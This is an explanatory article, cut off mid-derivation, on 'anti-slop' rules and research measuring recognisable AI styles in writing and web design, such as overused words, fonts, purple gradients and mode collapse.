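# Anti-slop rules: how design and writing instructions try to keep AI output from looking templated

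## What do people mean by a recognisable AI style?

Anti-slop rules are instructions meant to keep a language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, from using its habitual phrases, fonts and layouts. For example, if a user asks for a landing page (the page that introduces a product to visitors) without specifying its look, the model might use the typeface Inter, a purple gradient and three rounded cards. If a user asks for a story, it might name the heroine Elara.

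Both examples are realistic. Sahan writes in *How Claude Skills Improve Your Frontend Workflow* that people who have Claude build a landing page get Inter, purple-to-blue gradients and rounded cards on white. *Prompting for frontend aesthetics* (Rajasekaran, 2025), a guide on the website of Claude's maker, Anthropic, uses the request "Create a SaaS landing page for a project management tool" as a test case (SaaS is software that customers rent over the web). It reports that Claude, without guidance, often falls back on simple designs in white and purple. Elara comes from *Antislop*, where Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the story opening "Once upon a time, Princess". The model's next word is "Elara", though Madelyne, Nadia, Freya or Isolde would have worked as well. In one model they tested, the name appeared tens of thousands of times as often as in human writing.

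People complain about the name and the typeface Inter because they have seen both so many times. There is nothing wrong with either choice, and Inter is perfectly readable. Someone who saw either only once would pass over it.

### How a model arrives at a word or a font

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Catatonic", for instance, may be split into "cat" and "atonic". At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, software picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. A model writes a web page in the same way, because a page is code and its typeface appears there as a name. The same process produces "Inter" after a font setting and "Elara" after "Princess", which is why complaints about AI prose and design are so similar.

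The model first learns these probabilities in pretraining, by predicting the next token across an enormous body of text and code. Preference training then adjusts the model towards the outputs that people, or other models standing in for them, prefer in comparisons or rate more highly.

Sampling is the step in which a language model picks the next word. Always choosing the most likely word tends to produce bland, repetitive text, according to earlier research cited by Paech and colleagues. Most systems therefore choose at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually after discarding the least likely candidates. This adds little variety when one option is much more likely than the rest, so a name with a 90% chance still appears nine times in ten.

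Text placed before the request also changes the probabilities, and most anti-slop rules work through such text. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a product's developer puts before whatever the user types. Even a single sentence makes a difference, according to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, which gives the example of telling the model that it is a coding assistant specialising in Python. Standing instructions have to serve requests nobody has made yet, so they cannot be as specific as a single request. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* makes this point about standing context in general. Someone who writes design rules for a system prompt doesn't know whether the next user wants a law firm's website or a children's game, so it is easier to say what the page should avoid than what it should be.

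A skill file is a reusable text file of instructions for an AI agent (a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools). Anthropic introduced the format and, according to its *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, opened it as a standard for other platforms in December 2025. Under the Agent Skills standard, a skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md. The agent reads only each skill's name and description at startup, and reads the full instructions once a task matches the description. A long list of design rules therefore takes up almost no room until it is needed. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* skill is meant to avoid the landing page described above. It steers Claude away from generic system fonts, predictable purple gradients and cookie-cutter components, and it loads automatically when a user asks for an interface. Mill's *impeccable (design skill)*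 describes an extension of it with seven reference files and a curated list of things the model must not do.

### Two meanings of "slop"

Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025) traces "slop" from "soft mud" in the 1700s to food waste in the 1800s, as in pig slop, and then to rubbish in general.

The use of "slop" for AI output spread from online message boards in the spring of 2024. On 8 May, the programmer and widely read blogger Simon Willison took it up from a Twitter post that compared it with "spam". In *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, Willison (2024) wrote that some AI-generated content isn't slop, just as some promotional content isn't spam. The word fits material that is "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". Willison's example was a travel guide in which Microsoft had let AI recommend the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists.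 Later that month, Willison told the *Guardian* that the word "spam" had helped people understand that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour, and that "slop" might do the same for publishing unchecked AI text. By June, the *New York Times* had run an explainer on the term, which Bach (2024), in *Slop*, shared with a mailing list of word historians.

Dictionaries took up the word over the next year and a half. "Slop" lost to "brain rot" as Oxford's word of 2024, but Merriam-Webster chose it for 2025 (Willison, 2025). The committee of Australia's Macquarie Dictionary picked "AI slop" (Fortune, 2025), and *The Economist* also chose "slop", according to Language Log's *Slop*. The American Dialect Society voted for it in January 2026. Zimmer (2026), in *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"*, pointed out that the society's nominee a year earlier had been "AI slop", and that "slop" could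 now stand alone, with the AI often understood. People had also begun to use the word for things unrelated to AI. *ADS 2025 Word of the Year (WOTY)* (2026) records compounds such as "friend slop", for anything of little worth produced in bulk.

These definitions differ in emphasis. Merriam-Webster defines slop by its low quality and, usually, its quantity. Macquarie Dictionary's *Word of the Year 2025 Shortlist* (2025) adds that the content often contains errors and that the user never requested it. Willison's shortest version, in *41 posts tagged "slop"*, is "both unrequested and unreviewed", which concerns the publisher's conduct and not the quality of the material. But all of them describe junk that wastes the time of the people it reaches.

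People who build and tune models often use "slop" to mean a recognisable style. For Paech and colleagues, it consists of repetitive words and phrases that readers instantly recognise as AI-made, such as "voice barely above a whisper" or "it's not just X, it's Y". Rajasekaran describes what users call the "AI slop" aesthetic, meaning overused fonts, purple gradients and predictable layouts. A consultant's report can be full of this style even if the client asked for the report, the consultant checked every line and the findings are correct. Willison's definition would still cover worthless e-books that avoided all of those phrases. The main subject here is the style, because that is what a list of banned words or fonts can change. "Slop" will therefore mean AI output that people see as generic, repetitive or careless, with the stress on its recognisable look and sound.

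### Tells, defaults, house styles and bans

A tell is a feature of a text or design that makes people suspect a model made it. The term comes from poker, and as in poker, a tell is evidence that can mislead. What counts as a tell also depends on who is looking and when. For example, Rajasekaran recommends the typeface Fraunces as a strong choice for an editorial page, but *Claude Design is just a 30,000-character prompt in a trench coat* quotes instructions for Claude Design, Anthropic's design tool, that list Fraunces among the overused fonts.

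A default is what a model produces when the request leaves a choice open. "Write me a story" leaves open the main character's name and nearly everything else, and a request for a landing page might name the product but not the typeface, colour or layout. The model has to fill these gaps, so a default is not in itself a fault. The problem arises when many answers would be acceptable but the model's outputs concentrate on a few, which researchers call mode collapse.

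A house style is a set of defaults that recur together across unrelated requests to one model. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* uses almost the same term for that model's habits, which include a cream background with serif headings and appear in slide decks as well as on web pages. Different models have different house styles. When Paech and colleagues profiled the overused phrases of several models, the profiles clustered by model family. "The AI style" is therefore shorthand for several styles, and a list of tells drawn up for one model may fit another badly.

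A ban forbids a named word, phrase, font, colour or layout. It can be an instruction in the prompt, such as Rajasekaran's instruction to Claude to avoid Inter, Roboto and Arial. It can also be a mechanism that changes how the model's output is sampled. When a forbidden phrase appears, the software that Paech and colleagues built goes back to the start of the phrase, lowers the probability of the token that began it, and samples again. Anti-slop rules include bans written as instructions, as well as positive directions ("use warm, earthy colours") and self-checks, in which the model reviews its draft before handing it over.

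### Good, recognisable, or all alike

People who complain about AI style tend not to distinguish between how good a single output is, how easily people recognise it as AI-made, and how much outputs resemble one another. These don't always go together in practice, and a rule that helps with one may do nothing for the others.

Quality is the hardest to pin down. For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people with backgrounds in writing, journalism, linguistics, philosophy and language technology to define slop. Nine mentioned irrelevant content, seven factual errors, seven repetition and only two a templated structure. Three professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers to search queries, including a set of texts that all three read. They first judged whether each text was slop, then highlighted the faulty passages. For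 each pair of editors, between 64% and 80% of the highlighted passages in the articles overlapped, but their verdicts barely agreed. The pairs scored between −0.12 and 0.11 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa can understate agreement when one label is much rarer than the other, but a measure that corrects for this was still no higher than 0.21.

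So the editors could often point to the same weak sentences and still disagree on whether the whole text was slop. Their criteria also varied with the text's purpose, with factual errors and poor structure mattering most in the short answers, and tone, padding and relevance mattering more in the news articles. If "slop" is a judgement of quality, an instruction to avoid it doesn't make very clear what to avoid. An instruction to avoid the typeface Inter is clear, but it rules out a specific design choice rather than poor quality in general.

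Recognising an AI style depends on comparing it with what people make. Paech and colleagues measure this with an overrepresentation ratio, dividing how often a pattern occurs in model text by how often it occurs in human text. At a ratio of 1, the pattern doesn't help distinguish the two. A high ratio makes the pattern a possible sign of AI text, though readers still have to notice it. Shaib and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who know AI text well could identify it reliably without any training. They also stress that judging text to be slop is different from detecting AI text, since human writing can read as slop and some AI writing does not.

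Sameness is a property of a collection, so it cannot be seen in a single story. It also differs from repetition within a text. A sampling method that stops a model from repeating its own earlier sentences does not stop it from using the name Elara in story after story, because the method starts afresh with each one. Paech and colleagues make this point about one popular method. A convenient measure of sameness is the match rate, the chance that two independent outputs make the same choice, which equals the sum of the squared probabilities of the options.

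Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model names its princess Elara 60% of the time and picks each of four other names 10% of the time. The match rate is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.40, so the two princesses share a name in 40% of pairs of stories. A ban that completely eliminates Elara can lower or raise this rate, depending on which names replace hers. If her share spreads evenly over the other four names, each has a 25% chance and the match rate falls to 0.25. If it all goes to one of them, Freya, her share grows to 70% and the match rate rises to 0.52.

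The match rate and the overrepresentation ratio need not rise together. Nearly every web page with long passages of text sets them in dark type on a light background, whether a person or a model built it. The match rate is therefore high, but the overrepresentation ratio is close to 1, so the similarity doesn't suggest that a model made the pages. A phrase that a model uses in one story out of a hundred, and human authors use in one out of a million, is strong evidence that a model wrote the story, but it hardly makes the stories more alike. Neither measure assesses a story's quality.

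The central dispute is whether anti-slop rules produce variety or just another uniform style. Rajasekaran says that techniques that include naming the common defaults "reliably produce more distinctive output", but Anthropic warns that generic instructions such as "don't use cream" tend to move Claude Opus 4.8 to another fixed palette.

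## What are the signs of AI-made text and web pages, and how are they measured?

Determining whether a rule has changed a model's habits requires knowing what those habits were. Researchers have studied them in some detail for text, by counting words and grammatical constructions in large collections of documents and by paying readers to point out signs of AI writing. There is much less evidence on web pages, and most of it comes from designers describing what they keep seeing.

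### Counting overused words and phrases

As a formula, the overrepresentation ratio of a pattern p is

ρ(p) = m(p) / h(p)

where m(p) and h(p) are the pattern's frequencies in model text and in human text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a phrase turns up 400 times in 2 million words of stories by a model, or 200 times per million words. If it turns up 100 times in 50 million words of human writing, the human frequency is 2 per million, and the ratio is 200 / 2 = 100.

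Paech and colleagues used this ratio to profile individual models. They had each model write 2,000 pieces in response to creative-writing prompts from Reddit. For single words, their human baseline was wordfreq, a software library of general word frequencies. For phrases, it was a mix of Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. They removed function words such as "against" and "her" before counting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" covers sentences like "her heart hammered against her ribs". Google's model gemma-3-12b used that phrase at 1,192 times the human rate. The ratio was 2,882 for "shimmered" and 85,513 for "Elara".

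The ratio of 85,513 for Elara should be read with care because the name is so rare in human writing. If it made up one in every thousand words of the model's output, that ratio would mean people write it about once in 86 million words. With a name this rare, a handful of sentences in the human sample can determine the result. If the phrase in the invented example had appeared only once in the 50 million words of human writing, its ratio would have been 10,000. A second occurrence would cut that to 5,000, even though the model's behaviour would be the same. With no occurrences, the ratio is undefined, and the software that Paech and colleagues built handles such patterns separately. The ratio for Elara shows that the name is almost unknown outside model output, but it doesn't show that readers find the name 70 times as irritating as the phrase about a hammering heart.

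For common constructions, the ratio can understate how often readers see them. Paech and colleagues found that some models use "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often as people do. People write such sentences so often that the ratio could never reach the thousands, as it does for Elara, but a reader may still see the construction several times on a page.

To compare models, Paech and colleagues built a "slop fingerprint" for each one from its 120 most overrepresented words and its top 40 two-word and three-word phrases. A pattern had to occur in response to at least three different prompts, so a character's name repeated in one long story wouldn't count. They then grouped the models by how similar their pattern rankings were. Models from the same family ended up close together, but the fingerprints also had a lot in common. "Flickered" was on the lists of 66 of the 67 models, and "voice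 barely whisper" was on 46. One version of Mistral Small produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times in response to 96 prompts.

These fingerprints describe the models' fiction. Paech and colleagues point out that a model's overused patterns in professional writing will differ, so a list of banned phrases from this exercise would be of little use for a business report. The baseline for single words also isn't limited to stories. "Muttered" is on most of the lists, and novelists use it far more than people writing news or web pages do, so some of its ratio is probably due to the models writing fiction.

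### Grammar, with the genre held fixed

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) compared how humans and models continued the same texts. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including academic papers, news, fiction, blogs, film scripts and transcribed speech. They gave six models the first passage and asked them to write the next 500 words in the same style, tone and diction, then compared the results with the human author's second passage. After they discarded refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

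OpenAI's GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers did, and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of the texts GPT-4o wrote for the study, so its high ratio isn't just a result of the word being rare in human writing. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words would be unremarkable in a novel but odd in a newspaper article.

They also counted 66 linguistic features from a set that the linguist Douglas Biber developed. GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used nominalisations (nouns built from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 2.1 times the human rate, and passive sentences that don't mention who acted at about half the human rate. The two base versions of Llama 3, which hadn't had the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions,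 stayed much closer to human rates.

The grammatical ratios are small, but together they identify a text's source quite well. Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on the 66 features alone to attribute each text to one of the six models or to a human author. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for random guessing, and most of its mistakes confused a larger and a smaller version of the same model. It mislabeled 4.2% of model texts as human and 9.8% of human texts as model-written. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers tried similar classifiers on scientific abstracts, some of them written by the older GPT-3.5.

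Banning words such as "tapestry" would not remove the grammatical habits of AI text, which also appear when a model only edits what somebody else wrote. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays that people wrote with a model contained half as many pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays that people wrote alone. When asked to make only minimal edits to existing essays, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. People revising the same kind of essay typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%.

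However, edited text can be hard to tell from the original. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) describes a statistical model that used style features to separate scientific texts from versions that a language model had modified. Given one text of each kind, it would pick out the modified one about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is much weaker than Reinhart and colleagues' results, probably because most of an edited paper's content and wording still comes from its human author.

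### Traces in published science

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) looked at how much of the style reaches print, which these experiments don't measure. Their paper, *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, covers 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and borrows its method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. For each word, they used the share of abstracts containing it in 2021 and 2022 to project an expected share for 2024, then compared that with the actual share. The method needs no sample of known AI text, so they didn't have to guess which models scientists use or what they ask for.

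"Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, and "underscores" in 13.8 times as many. Kobak and colleagues also report the difference between the observed and expected shares of abstracts, because a ratio can understate changes in common words. If a word goes from 50% of abstracts to 60%, its ratio is only 1.2, but an extra tenth of all abstracts now contain it. By this measure, "potential" rose most, with a share 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

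Vocabulary always changes a little, so the researchers ran the same analysis on earlier years. They counted 190 excess words in 2021, at the height of the pandemic, and 454 in 2024. The pandemic words almost all described subject matter, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir". The 2024 words were almost all style words, such as "delve", and two-thirds of those were verbs. A medical event is unlikely to explain such a widespread change in style.

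The differences also give a minimum for how many abstracts a model helped write. If the share of abstracts containing "potential" is 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, models presumably helped write at least 5.2% of all abstracts. Combining words raises this minimum. A set of 291 rarer words gave 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%. Kobak and colleagues put the minimum at 13.5% for 2024. It was about 5% for the United Kingdom and 41% for computational papers from China.

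Two of the same researchers have since shown how far the true share can exceed such a minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, analysed the full text of 1.19 million open-access papers. In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in their collection contained the word "these", and the earlier trend predicted 33%. The difference is 17 points. But abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway cannot add to the difference, however many of them a model rewrote. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore divide by the share that would not have contained it:

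minimum share = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = 0.17 / 0.67 ≈ 0.25

They then apply the same formula to large sets of words. If the set is large enough, almost every text that a model has edited will contain at least one of its words, so the minimum comes close to the true share. In simulations where they knew the true share, the method was off by less than two percentage points.

By this estimate, models helped write 31% of abstracts in 2024 and 68% in December 2025. That December, an estimated 89% of full papers had signs of a model's help somewhere in the text. Holzwarth and colleagues also looked at random 255-word passages and found signs in 68% of those from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections.

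The estimate assumes that, without language models, scientists' vocabulary would have kept to its 2018–2022 trend for another three years. Some scientists may have picked up "delve" from reading AI text, and others may now avoid it on purpose. Holzwarth and colleagues don't know which effect is stronger, but they think both are small compared with the effect of direct editing by models. The 2025 estimates are 85% for South Korea and 28% for the United Kingdom, but this gap is hard to interpret because, as Kobak and colleagues had already suggested, native speakers might be better at noticing and deleting the words that models overuse. The estimates also can't show whether a particular paper is AI-assisted, because many people already used words like "crucial" before 2022.

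### What readers notice

Some people are very good at telling whether a single text was written by AI. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested this with 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and 150 counterparts written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, with the same titles and similar lengths. In the first batch of 60, four people who didn't use language models for writing did little better than guessing. They flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used models for writing caught 93% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged fewer than 5% of the human ones. Over all 300 articles, the majority vote of these five was wrong once.

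Russell and colleagues recruited four of the five readers because their backgrounds resembled that of a person who had done almost perfectly. The result therefore shows what practised readers can do, but is only weak evidence about the average reader. It is also limited to short, professionally edited journalism and models from 2024.

The readers explained each decision in a paragraph. They mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and sentence structure in 36%, including "not only ... but also" and lists of exactly three items. They mentioned a lack of originality in about a quarter and quotations in 22%, often because all the experts quoted in an article sounded alike. Only one of the five readers paid attention to names, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles and 70% of the Claude articles included someone named Emily or Sarah.

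Vocabulary was the readers' most common clue, but it could mislead them. When they mistook a human article for AI, it was often because its author had used a word like "delve" or "crucial". One reader relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude. In the batch with Claude's articles, this reader caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 30% of the human ones, which fits the finding that fingerprints differ between model families.

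For the last batch, the researchers compiled the readers' clues into a guidebook and told o1-pro to avoid them. The readers' majority vote was still right about all 60 articles, but one reader, who had come to treat slang and contractions as signs of a human author, missed every AI article. The AI articles also had a new tell: they used titles like "Dr." and "Prof." much more often than the journalists did.

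Recognising AI text is easier than agreeing on what is wrong with it. Shaib and colleagues took the news articles for their study of slop from the same collection and had three copy-editors label each fault. The most common labels were structure (meaning repetition and formulaic patterns), on 75% of the texts, and tone, on 71%. They were also among the labels the editors agreed on least. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the editors scored 0.15 for structure and 0.24 for tone, compared with 0.75 for factual errors. So a rule against "formulaic structure" targets a common complaint, but two editors may well disagree about whether a draft has followed it. Shaib and colleagues also found that language models couldn't identify slop reliably, which is a bad sign for rules that tell a model to check its own draft.

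### Do current models show the same signs?

Em-dashes have been treated as a sign of both human and AI writing, depending on the date. Russell and colleagues' readers thought AI articles had perfect grammar and few dashes, so a dash suggested a human author. By October 2025, the editors of Wikipedia's list of AI signs were discussing em-dashes as a possible sign of AI writing. In August 2026, *The Economist* counted punctuation in text from the latest models. Only Claude used more em-dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used the fewest of any writer in the comparison, according to the results quoted by Gruber (2026) on his technology blog, Daring Fireball. The models also wrote longer sentences than people, with fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses.

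Researchers still find other habits in model-written text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counts 2,787 uses of "one of the most" in its model-written texts and 870 in its large collection of human texts. If the two collections are about the same size, models use the phrase only about three times as often as people do, and few people would think to ban it. The paper also finds that people use a wider range of words and phrases than models do.

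Models still differ from one another. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) maps reviews by six models so that similar texts lie close together, and each model's reviews form their own cluster. Maps of this kind can exaggerate the gaps between groups, but the clusters are consistent with the results from the fingerprints and the grammatical classifier.

### Wikipedia's list

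Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing* is a catalogue to help editors find undisclosed AI text in the encyclopedia. Its maintainers belong to WikiProject AI Cleanup, a volunteer group that has tracked such text since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. The entry on exaggerated importance lists words to watch, such as "pivotal" and "evolving landscape", and gives real examples, including one that describes the founding of Catalonia's statistical institute as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain".

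The volunteers also report that models tend to replace unusual facts with generic praise. For example, the "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry". A word count would not catch the missing fact, and banning the second phrase, though easy, would not restore it.

In October 2026 the volunteers listed the most common signs in new AI text on Wikipedia. The list included leftover Markdown (the symbols that chatbots use for formatting), disclaimers about which sources were available, and vague claims that one thing is connected with another, but it did not include the word "delve".

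The volunteers caution that the list is advice, not Wikipedia policy, and that some signs may mean nothing outside Wikipedia. They add that people also write this way, since models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia. FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes an earlier version's assurance that "No one is taking your em-dashes away". In the current version, the volunteers ask editors not to treat the signs as the problem to fix, because removing them, as an anti-slop rule copied from the list would, can hide deeper faults and make AI text harder to detect.

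The Decoder adds that the guide recommends looking for a combination of signs. To see why, suppose a phrase appears in 20% of AI texts and 2% of human texts, a ratio of 10, and that 100 of 1,000 texts are AI-made. The phrase will appear in 20 AI texts and 18 human ones, so a text containing it has only a 53% chance of being AI-made. If a second sign is equally common in each group and occurs independently of the first, both will appear in an average of 4 AI texts and 0.36 human ones, which raises the chance to 92%. In practice, signs often occur together, in human writing too, so a second sign usually adds less.

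### Web pages

The first widely named signs of an AI-made page were the Inter font, purple gradients and rounded cards, as in the guides by Rajasekaran and Sahan. Such guides are useful evidence about Claude's defaults, but they don't compare how often these features appear on AI-made and human-made pages, as the word studies do for text.

Donska (2026), in *AI Makes Bad Design Look Good Enough*, adds signs from inside software products, such as dashboards of neat cards with a donut chart in the top right corner, and three-step introductions for new users with a row of progress dots. Donska, a designer, reviewed more than a dozen subscription software products in 2026 and couldn't tell them apart without looking at the brief. This is one person's experience, with no comparison group. Donska also writes that in the early 2010s designers everywhere put fake linen behind their interfaces and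 reflections under their logos, without any help from AI. So similarity alone doesn't show that a model made a page.

Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, studied how vibe-coded websites might come to look alike. Vibe coding means describing what you want in ordinary language and letting a model write the code. They reviewed 63 academic papers, blog posts and forum discussions about it, and one of them spent a week building websites with six popular tools. A typical request was short, and the model then chose the layout, colours and components all at once. In one case the models gave a Japanese website a sparse, minimalist layout, and the stated reason was cultural preference, although Japanese web design tends to favour dense pages. The paper treats uniform design as a risk and suggests ways to reduce it, but doesn't count how many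 sites look alike.

The methods for text could also work for web pages. Researchers could count how many newly launched sites in a sample use Inter or a purple gradient, and compare that with the trend in archived pages from before 2022, as Kobak and colleagues did with words. The ratios would probably be much lower than the one for Elara. If one human-built site in five used Inter, the ratio for Inter could not exceed 5, even if every AI-made page used it. A score that combined several signs would distinguish AI-made pages better, but only if researchers also tested it on pages built by people, because a designer who starts from a popular template may get the typeface, the gradient and the cards all at once.

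## Why do models keep producing the same style?

Overrepresentation ratios measure how a model's writing differs from people's, but not how much its outputs resemble one another. Researchers agree that the outputs are similar, but disagree about how similar they are and why.

### How alike are the outputs?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, chosen from a collection of 26,070 that people had sent to a chatbot. Each model answered each request 50 times, with sampling settings that allow plenty of randomness. The paper compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common.

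The paper gives detailed results for 25 models. When a single model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When describing a collection of iPhone cases, for example, DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both used the phrases "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Most of the models' metaphors about time compared it to a river.

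A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know how similar two independent answers to the same request would normally be. Jiang and colleagues compared it only with the similarity of answers to different requests, which is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to one request share a topic, a language and a rough length, so they will easily score higher than that. Using answers from 43 of the original models, they examined pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as one calling time a river and the other calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Same-request pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often. Some of the effect therefore survives the stricter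 comparison, but it is much smaller than the original comparison suggested.

Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated part of the experiment with 15 models, most of them newer. Answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, so the problem persisted in newer models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor for time, 85% used a river, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

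Neither study compares the models with people, who have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) does make a direct comparison, dividing each model's match rate on survey questions by that of human respondents to three large social surveys. For three of the four small models tested, the median ratio was between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were typically less varied than people's. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models' solutions were more varied than those of human programmers. Mode collapse is therefore common, but it depends on the model and the task.

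### Common patterns in the training data

The purple gradient is the most popular example of a default that supposedly comes from training data. In August 2025, Adam Wathan, the creator of Tailwind CSS, a widely used toolkit for styling web pages, apologised on X for making every button in Tailwind UI "bg-indigo-500" five years earlier, leading to "every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo" (a UI is a user interface). According to gradientshub's *AI Color Trend*, which quotes the post, indigo spread through articles, code snippets and mock-ups that ended up in training data, and models learned to treat it as the normal colour for a web page. West, in *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)*, writes that "we know exactly why it happens".

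Wathan has first-hand knowledge of only the start of this story. The indigo buttons belonged to Tailwind UI, a collection of ready-made components that his company sells. Tailwind CSS itself could not have had a default indigo button. In an interview in longform.social's *Tailwind CSS v4, The Evolution and Technical Journey*, Wathan explains that it has no pre-styled buttons, cards or tables, only small classes that each set a property such as a colour or a text size. Tailwind's popularity makes the copying plausible. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026) in January, Wathan wrote that Tailwind "is bigger than it ever has been". But Wathan offered no evidence about what AI companies train on, and Zuo presents the apology as a joke in *An Accidental Choice, a Butterfly Effect, and the Future of AI Aesthetics*.

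The Fountain Institute's *7 Tells that a UI is AI-Generated* instead attributes the purple to the marketing pages of software companies such as Notion, Linear and Vercel. It calls purple-to-blue the most common gradient in the industry but gives no counts. This would explain the gradient, which a plain indigo button doesn't. Both explanations could be partly right. Researchers could test the Tailwind account by training two small models on the same web pages, with the indigo changed to another colour for one of them. Without such a test, the Tailwind account remains a plausible inference.

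In any case, common patterns in the data cannot be the whole cause. Rajasekaran describes Claude's generic designs as "on distribution", meaning typical of what the model has learned. But a faithful sample of the training data would include unusual pages as well as typical ones. Skobelev and colleagues prove a version of this point:

|C(data) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

Here C is the match rate, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. If KL is 0.01, the model's match rate can differ from the data's by at most 0.1. If KL is zero, the model is exactly as varied as its data. So if one page in five in the data had indigo buttons, a model that had learned the data perfectly would put them on about one page in five when the request doesn't mention colour.

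Pretraining can explain why indigo is a model's most likely choice, but not why it appears nearly every time. It explains even less about Elara, a name people hardly ever write. The base versions of Llama 3 that Reinhart and colleagues tested used most grammatical features at close to human rates, which suggests that much of the style comes from later training.

### Requests that leave choices open

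Many different jokes would satisfy the request "Tell me a joke about coffee." In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all told the same one, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged.

A request for a website, such as "a playful website appealing to children", leaves even more undecided. Five of the six tools that Shin and colleagues examined went ahead without asking for more detail. The sixth, Replit, asked for a specification if the request was too short.

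Entire pages can look alike because the model makes many choices at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model uses its default typeface, palette and layout 80% of the time each, independently of one another. All three will appear together on 51% of its pages (0.8³). If human designers chose each of those options 20% of the time, the combination would appear on fewer than 1% of their pages.

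Experimental evidence suggests that wording matters. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five other versions of the metaphor request, including one that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés. With the two most effective versions, the most common idea for a topic fell from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers. But the number of distinct ideas did not reliably increase, and more answers were hard to classify.

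An open request lets a model repeat itself, but it doesn't explain why the model picks the same option each time when many would work.

### Rewards for familiar text

Earlier studies often blamed preference training for the loss of variety, usually because of flaws in the training method. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that part of the problem lies in the judgements themselves. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and that text which is easy to process seems truer and better. If so, someone choosing between two equally good answers will tend to prefer the more conventional one. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. They write the reward, the score that training tries to increase, as

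r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + ε(x) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- x is the request and y is an answer to it.
- r_true is how well the answer really does the job.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference model, the model before preference training, gives answer y to request x. It stands in for how typical the answer is.
- α is the strength of the bias. At zero, familiarity earns nothing, and above zero, more typical answers get a higher reward.
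- ε(x) is a noise term that depends only on the request.

Training then looks for the model π that maximises

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its size. Without it, the model could drift into strange text that happens to score well. This problem has a known exact solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

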